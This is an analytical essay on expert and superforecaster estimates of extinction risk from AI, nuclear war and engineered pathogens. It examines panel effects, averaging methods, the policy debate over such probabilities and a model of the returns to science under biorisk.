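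The correlation may have causes other than a belief about how fragile the world is. Some people may use larger numbers than others for "very unlikely". The risks also overlap. Hadshar lists nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways participants thought AI might kill people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those discussing nuclear risk were unsure how transformative AI would affect it. The nuclear question covered any "incidents involving nuclear weapons", so an AI that launched missiles could count towards both the AI and nuclear totals. Anyone worried about AI would then have a reason to raise their nuclear estimate too.

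Overlap of this kind can hide a large difference. Suppose someone gives a 2.5% chance to extinction caused by AI without nuclear weapons, 0.5% to extinction caused by AI with them, and 0.05% to extinction caused by a nuclear war that people start. Counting the 0.5% in both totals gives 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear weapons, which are the experts' medians. The AI total is about 5.5 times the nuclear total, but this person thinks AI is 60 times as likely to end humanity as a nuclear war started by people.

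### Each expert figure comes from a different panel

The superforecasters' medians for AI and nuclear war come from the same 88 people, but each expert median comes only from specialists in that risk. The order of the expert medians may therefore differ from every one of these specialists' own ranking of the two risks.

Suppose Kofi, an AI researcher, gives AI a 3% chance of causing extinction and nuclear war a 0.1% chance. Lena, who works on nuclear weapons, gives AI 0.1% and nuclear war 0.55%. If we use only each person's estimate for their own field, AI seems about 5.5 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But Kofi thinks AI is 30 times as likely, and Lena thinks nuclear war is the greater danger.

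If specialists all exaggerated the risk from their own subject equally, the comparison would not be distorted. The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk also depends on whose nuclear forecast is used. Experts in other fields put extinction from nuclear war at 0.19%, and the AI specialists' 3% for AI is about 16 times that. AI researchers were the largest group of specialists in the tournament and probably made up most of the experts in other fields, so a ratio of 16 may be closer than 5.5 to what the AI specialists themselves believed. With the general existential-risk experts' 0.7% for nuclear war, the ratio falls to 4.3.

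The three groups of experts gave such similar figures for the risk of nuclear catastrophe that it hardly matters which group's figure we use. The AI specialists' 12% for AI catastrophe is 1.5 to 1.7 times as high as each of those figures. But the AI figure in this comparison always comes from the AI specialists, so we would also need to know what the nuclear specialists thought about AI.

Engineered pathogens rank second in the experts' extinction order because of the seven biorisk specialists' answers. Williams reports that all the experts, taken as one group, rank biological risk below both AI and nuclear war, for catastrophe and for extinction. She writes that every type of expert did so, including domain experts. For extinction, that conflicts with her figure of about 1% from biorisk specialists, which is higher than the nuclear specialists' 0.55%. The ranking by all the experts together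 deserves more weight here because it doesn't compare one small panel's answers with another's.

Ord also ranks AI first, then engineered pathogens, then nuclear war, and some experts had told superforecasters that they relied on his book. But the experts can't all have copied him. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that the nuclear specialists' median was 5.5 times Ord's figure, even though Ord used a broader definition, which should give a higher number. The reader found this especially surprising because the sample had so many links to effective altruism.

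Even a single panel's medians can give a misleading order. Imagine three people who estimate both risks.

| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Pia | 1% | 1.5% |
| Quentin | 3% | 4% |
| Rosa | 5% | 0.1% |

The medians are 3% for AI and 1.5% for nuclear war, so AI appears twice as likely. But two of the three, Pia and Quentin, think nuclear war is more likely. Something similar happens in the pooled data, where AI is ten times as likely as nuclear war at the median, although the ratio is close to five in each group's published medians.

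Researchers could avoid both problems by calculating each participant's ratio and then taking the median of the ratios. They could also count how many people in each group put AI above nuclear war. Both are possible with the tournament's data because nearly everyone answered the questions on AI and nuclear war.

### Where participants would put money and people

The organisers also asked participants to divide resources among the dangers, in surveys before and after the tournament. Because each person divided a single total, these answers don't combine the views of separate panels. Hadshar describes three questions:

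- how to divide an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk;
- how to divide the time of 100 new researchers who could work in many fields;
- how to divide $50 billion for avoiding catastrophic risks, in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on them.

Both groups answered three questions in each of two surveys, and AI received the largest share in eleven of the twelve results. The exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

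This is more agreement than the probabilities suggest, but deciding where to spend money is different from judging which risk is larger. A person can think AI less likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe and still give it the next $10,000, if much less money has gone to it so far. If each doubling of spending on a danger removes the same share of the risk, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the risk divided by the money already spent. By the superforecasters' medians for catastrophe, the next dollar would do about five times as much good on AI if nuclear risk had already received ten times as much money (2.13 ÷ 1 against 4 ÷ 10). If nobody had spent anything, the best split would match the relative sizes of the risks, with 65% for nuclear war and 35% for AI.

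Hadshar suggests that participants may have thought AI was underfunded, while superforecasters still wanted nuclear risk to receive more in total. AI's share was smallest on the $50 billion question in both groups and both surveys, which is consistent with this explanation.

The wording may also matter. The $10,000 was for existential risk and the $50 billion was for catastrophic risk. Superforecasters thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction and nuclear war the most likely cause of catastrophe, so they could have followed their own probability estimates both times, without any view about which danger was underfunded.

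Neither explanation accounts for the survey before the tournament, in which superforecasters also gave AI the largest share of the $50 billion. Some of them may have become less worried about AI over the four months, as the small fall in their median for extinction suggests. Different people may also have answered the two surveys. Comparing the answers of those who completed both would show whether individual superforecasters moved nuclear risk into first place.

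## Can the estimates guide decisions while the groups disagree?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, set off a public argument about the value of such estimates when he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he thought this more than 10% likely within the next decade. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that other prominent researchers backed him, including Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who thought 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

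Hubinger's figure is far above the XPT's medians. The median AI expert gave a 1.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2050, and Hubinger's figure is at least nine times as high for a date about 14 years earlier. AI experts may have become more worried since 2022, but LEAP's experts in 2026 still gave only a 2% chance of even an AI catastrophe by 2050.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against relying on such estimates, two years before this dispute. They object to governments using extinction forecasts, but not to researchers making them or companies using them. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, owes those people reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch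 is not such a reason, even when expressed as a percentage.

They find no basis better than a hunch for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Car insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction from AI. We can learn little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Physics can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests also help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

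Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record wouldn't settle the matter either, because scoring can't detect forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

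These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters differ only on questions with a true probability below 1%, and those are just one question in a hundred. A test of only rare events would need far fewer questions. For example, with 1,000 unrelated events that each have a 0.1% chance, a forecaster who says 0.1% every time will get a better logarithmic score than one who says 1%, unless at least four of the events happen. The chance of that is about 2%.

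Researchers can also test forecasters on risks with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his colleagues had started a large experiment on how to get better forecasts of unlikely events. But someone who accurately estimates the risk of dying from a bee sting may still know nothing useful about AI, so this work can't make up for the lack of similar cases.

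Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Recruitment for the XPT gives this some support. Three superforecasters turned Karger down because they thought the risks were too small to be worth their time. But he also thought some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the risks than spend 50 hours forecasting them.

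Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave these aside. They argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. The burden of proof may determine who has to justify a policy, but it doesn't change the size of the risk. A reader replied that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make the risk worse.

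The 2026 critics also objected to how people use the numbers. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, such as scams that use faked videos. Shendruk's own article shows how easily a forecast loses its details, since it quotes Hubinger's deadline correctly as the next decade and then restates it as 2030. Harford worries that even an accurate forecast can leave out what matters. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Harford would rather have such planners imagine different futures in detail.

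But forecasts and scenarios can be used together, as Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He adds that stated probabilities let everyone see who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, because people can check them. The remaining dispute is whether skill at those forecasts carries over to estimating extinction risk. In the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to estimates of long-run risk.

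### What people gain by stating them

A government has to judge how large a risk is even if it refuses to use numbers. If it spends nothing on preventing extinction from AI, it is acting as though the risk is very small or can't be reduced. Stating that assumption, as Karger recommends, lets others challenge it. Published medians also let people compare an individual's claim with the views of a group. For example, anyone who knew the XPT's results could see that Hubinger was unusually worried even for an AI expert.

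Even the lower estimates are high for an event of this size, as Karger said of the XPT, where the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1%. A 0.38% chance of extinction from AI alone, in a world of eight billion people, is an expected loss of about 30 million lives. The skeptics in the 2023 debate gave a much lower figure for this century, but put the chance of a bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%. Rodriguez inferred that both sides might want many of the same precautions, though with different urgency. Karger thought they might also agree on policies such as making AI companies liable for harm. But he was speculating, and a skeptic who expects the danger after 2100 could reasonably leave some of the work to people who will know more about it.

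Narayanan and Kapoor warn against multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile, because the reward would be infinite. If the loss from extinction includes all future lives, almost any probability could justify almost any policy. But 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and people routinely insure against less likely events. The comparison fits better when an argument depends on probabilities of one in a billion, or on counting trillions of people who may never live.

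A more serious problem is that someone who says 0.38% may not mean 1 in 260. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI while putting the chance of extinction at about 15%.

In the XPT's public survey, the median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when people saw examples of rare events and answered in odds instead of percentages. After the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list, so they may have meant only "very unlikely".

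As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of the XPT's estimates comes from the format of the questions. Karger and his colleagues still see value in the method for high-stakes debates, but they acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

### Averaging can change the ranking

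A decision-maker who wants a single number could average the two groups' estimates, usually with either the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the second, we convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), take the square root of their product, and convert the result back into a probability. For extinction from AI, the odds are 0.0309 for experts and 0.0038 for superforecasters, which gives combined odds of 0.0109, or a probability of 1.07%.

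| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.312% | 0.202% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 0.505% | 0.100% |

AI ranks first by both the arithmetic and the geometric mean, but the order of the other two risks depends on which mean is used. By the arithmetic mean, engineered pathogens are 1.6 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but by the geometric mean they are half as likely.

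This happens because the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the higher estimate. If superforecasters had put engineered pathogens at 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would have stayed at about 0.5%, while the geometric mean would have fallen tenfold. The ratio between the two groups' estimates is largest for pathogens, so the choice of rule matters most there.

The ranking can still depend on the averaging rule when the groups get unequal weights. Pathogens rank above nuclear war if the experts get more than about 12% of the weight in an arithmetic mean, or more than about 77% in a geometric mean. Someone who gives superforecasters twice as much weight as experts would therefore get opposite rankings from the two rules.

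Each rule suits a different view of why the groups disagree. If there is a 50% chance that the experts are right about AI and a 50% chance that the superforecasters are, the probability of extinction is half of 3% plus half of 0.38%, or 1.69%. This is the arithmetic mean, the right number for calculating an average loss. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are trying to estimate the same odds and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because their errors then tend to cancel out when we multiply the odds.

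People who combine forecasts don't agree on a default method. *Dissolving AI risk*, an analysis of uncertainty about AI, used a geometric mean. A reader thought it greatly overstated how confident anyone should be in that choice, and the author accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means. The geometric mean also has a practical drawback, because one forecast of exactly zero makes the result zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* left out such forecasts on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will not go extinct, but supposed that the forecasters meant "astronomically low".

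Any average of the two groups' estimates will fall between them, but the true risk may not. Karger warned against assuming that it does, because the groups could be both too high or both too low. Shendruk goes further and argues that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. That is true if the forecasts contain no information. If they contain some, averaging can cancel out individual errors, but not an error that all the forecasters share.

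### Trying both estimates

Karger advises making the decision once with each group's estimate and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI. By the superforecasters' median, it would save about 300,000 lives on average, at $33,000 each. By the experts' median, it would save 2.4 million, at about $4,200 each. A government willing to pay $100,000 to save a life should fund the programme whichever group it trusts. A government willing to pay only $10,000 should fund it only if it trusts the experts.

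This calculation also requires an estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk, which the XPT didn't ask for. Participants estimated the overall risk, so they had to guess which policies governments would adopt. Some may therefore have given low estimates because they expected people to take precautions. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If we expect people to deflect it, the chance of extinction is low, but that isn't a reason to cancel the deflection mission. Williams suggests that future studies ask for separate estimates under different policies.

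### A real case: should science go faster?

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, used both groups' forecasts to analyze whether speeding up science does more good than harm. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward a time when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. To measure the value of a year of science, he compared the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year.

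Clancy explains the trade-off with a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. The child is born just as the dangerous period begins, and from then on everyone has an extra annual chance, d, of dying in an engineered pandemic. If a year of science makes this period start a year earlier, both descendants face that extra chance, for a total expected loss of 2d lifetimes. The same year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The year of science is worth it if 2d is less than the sum of these gains, so d must be below about 0.19%. Clancy's fuller baseline model gives a limit of about 0.15%.

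To estimate d, he used the XPT's forecasts of engineered pandemics. He had to guess some inputs, such as that a pandemic that kills between 1% and 10% of humanity would kill 2% on average, and that the dangerous period would begin in about 2038. The table gives his results. The return is how much more welfare a dollar creates when spent on science than when given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

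| Forecasts used | Added yearly chance of death (d) | Return on science |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous period | 0% | 331 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 |
| Experts | 0.0385% | 239 |

The experts' d is about 18 times the superforecasters', but both are well below the limit. (Clancy's preferred model still gives a high return, about 70.) If we count only deaths in pandemics that humanity survives, the groups' disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

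Newer forecasts could change this. The experts in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* expected the risk of a large human-caused epidemic to rise fivefold once AI could match expert virologists, as it now can. Five times the experts' d is 0.19%, above the limit of 0.15%. But nobody asked those experts whether the risk of much larger pandemics would rise by the same factor.

### When extinction enters the calculation

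The two groups' forecasts lead to different decisions once Clancy includes extinction. He estimates that the yearly chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen during the dangerous period is 1 in 625,000 using the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 4,375 using the experts'. Whether a year of science is worth this extra danger depends on the value of humanity's future. Clancy measures that value in years of the current welfare of everyone alive, so a future worth 500 years is as good as 500 more years like this one.

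In his simpler model, using the superforecasters' forecasts, a year of science is worth about 0.146 of such a year, but it also adds one more year with a 1 in 625,000 chance of losing the future. The gain and the loss are equal if the future is worth about 91,000 years (0.146 × 625,000). If it is worth more, pausing science is better. A second model, which treats health more realistically, gives a lower threshold.

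| Forecasts used | Threshold, simpler model | Threshold, realistic health |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 90,964 years | 18,967 years |
| Experts | 472 years | 95 years |

These thresholds are easier to judge as discount rates, the percentage by which we value welfare less for each year we have to wait for it. Clancy assumes a constant population whose income grows by 1% a year. At a discount rate of 0.2%, which an earlier report on the returns to research used, the future is worth about 1,750 years. Pausing science is then better under the experts' forecasts in both models, and continuing is better under the superforecasters'. At 1.1%, the lowest rate in the US government's guidance for the very long run, the future is worth about 130 years. Continuing is still better under the superforecasters' forecasts, but under the experts' forecasts the better choice depends on the model.

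The XPT also asked participants how many more people would ever be born, so we can compare each group's risk estimates with its own view of the future. Williams reports medians of 500 billion for superforecasters and 135 billion for experts. At today's life expectancy and population, these come to about 4,500 and 1,200 years. The experts' figure is above both of their thresholds and the superforecasters' is below both of theirs, so the two groups' forecasts again lead to different decisions.

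But a median leaves out the small chance of an enormous future. The superforecasters' 90% interval ran up to 100 trillion births. If this means a 5% chance of at least that many, that alone adds five trillion births to the average, or about 45,000 years' worth. This is more than the superforecasters' lower threshold, so even their forecasts could favour a pause. Clancy shows that even a one-in-a-trillion chance that humans will colonise the galaxy could make the future worth a million years, which would outweigh the benefits of science on either group's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal's wager is fair in this case.

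The superforecasters' thresholds also depend on which of their answers we use. Their median for extinction from engineered pathogens was about ten times higher at the start of the tournament. A yearly risk ten times higher would lower their thresholds to roughly 1,900 and 9,100 years. The 4,500 years based on their median forecast of births would then fall between the two thresholds.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but he also considers how the choice between the two groups could matter less. Better scientific institutions might make the dangerous period safer as well as bring it forward, for example by helping defences improve faster than weapons. He assumes a 2% chance each year that something transforms the world and ends the period, so it would last about 50 years on average. Starting it a year earlier would therefore add about 2% to humanity's total exposure.

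A programme that also cut the yearly risk of extinction by more than 2% would lower the total risk, whichever group is right and however much the future is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But a 2% cut is a demanding standard. Clancy estimates that a year of science normally reduces ordinary risks of death by only about 0.26%.
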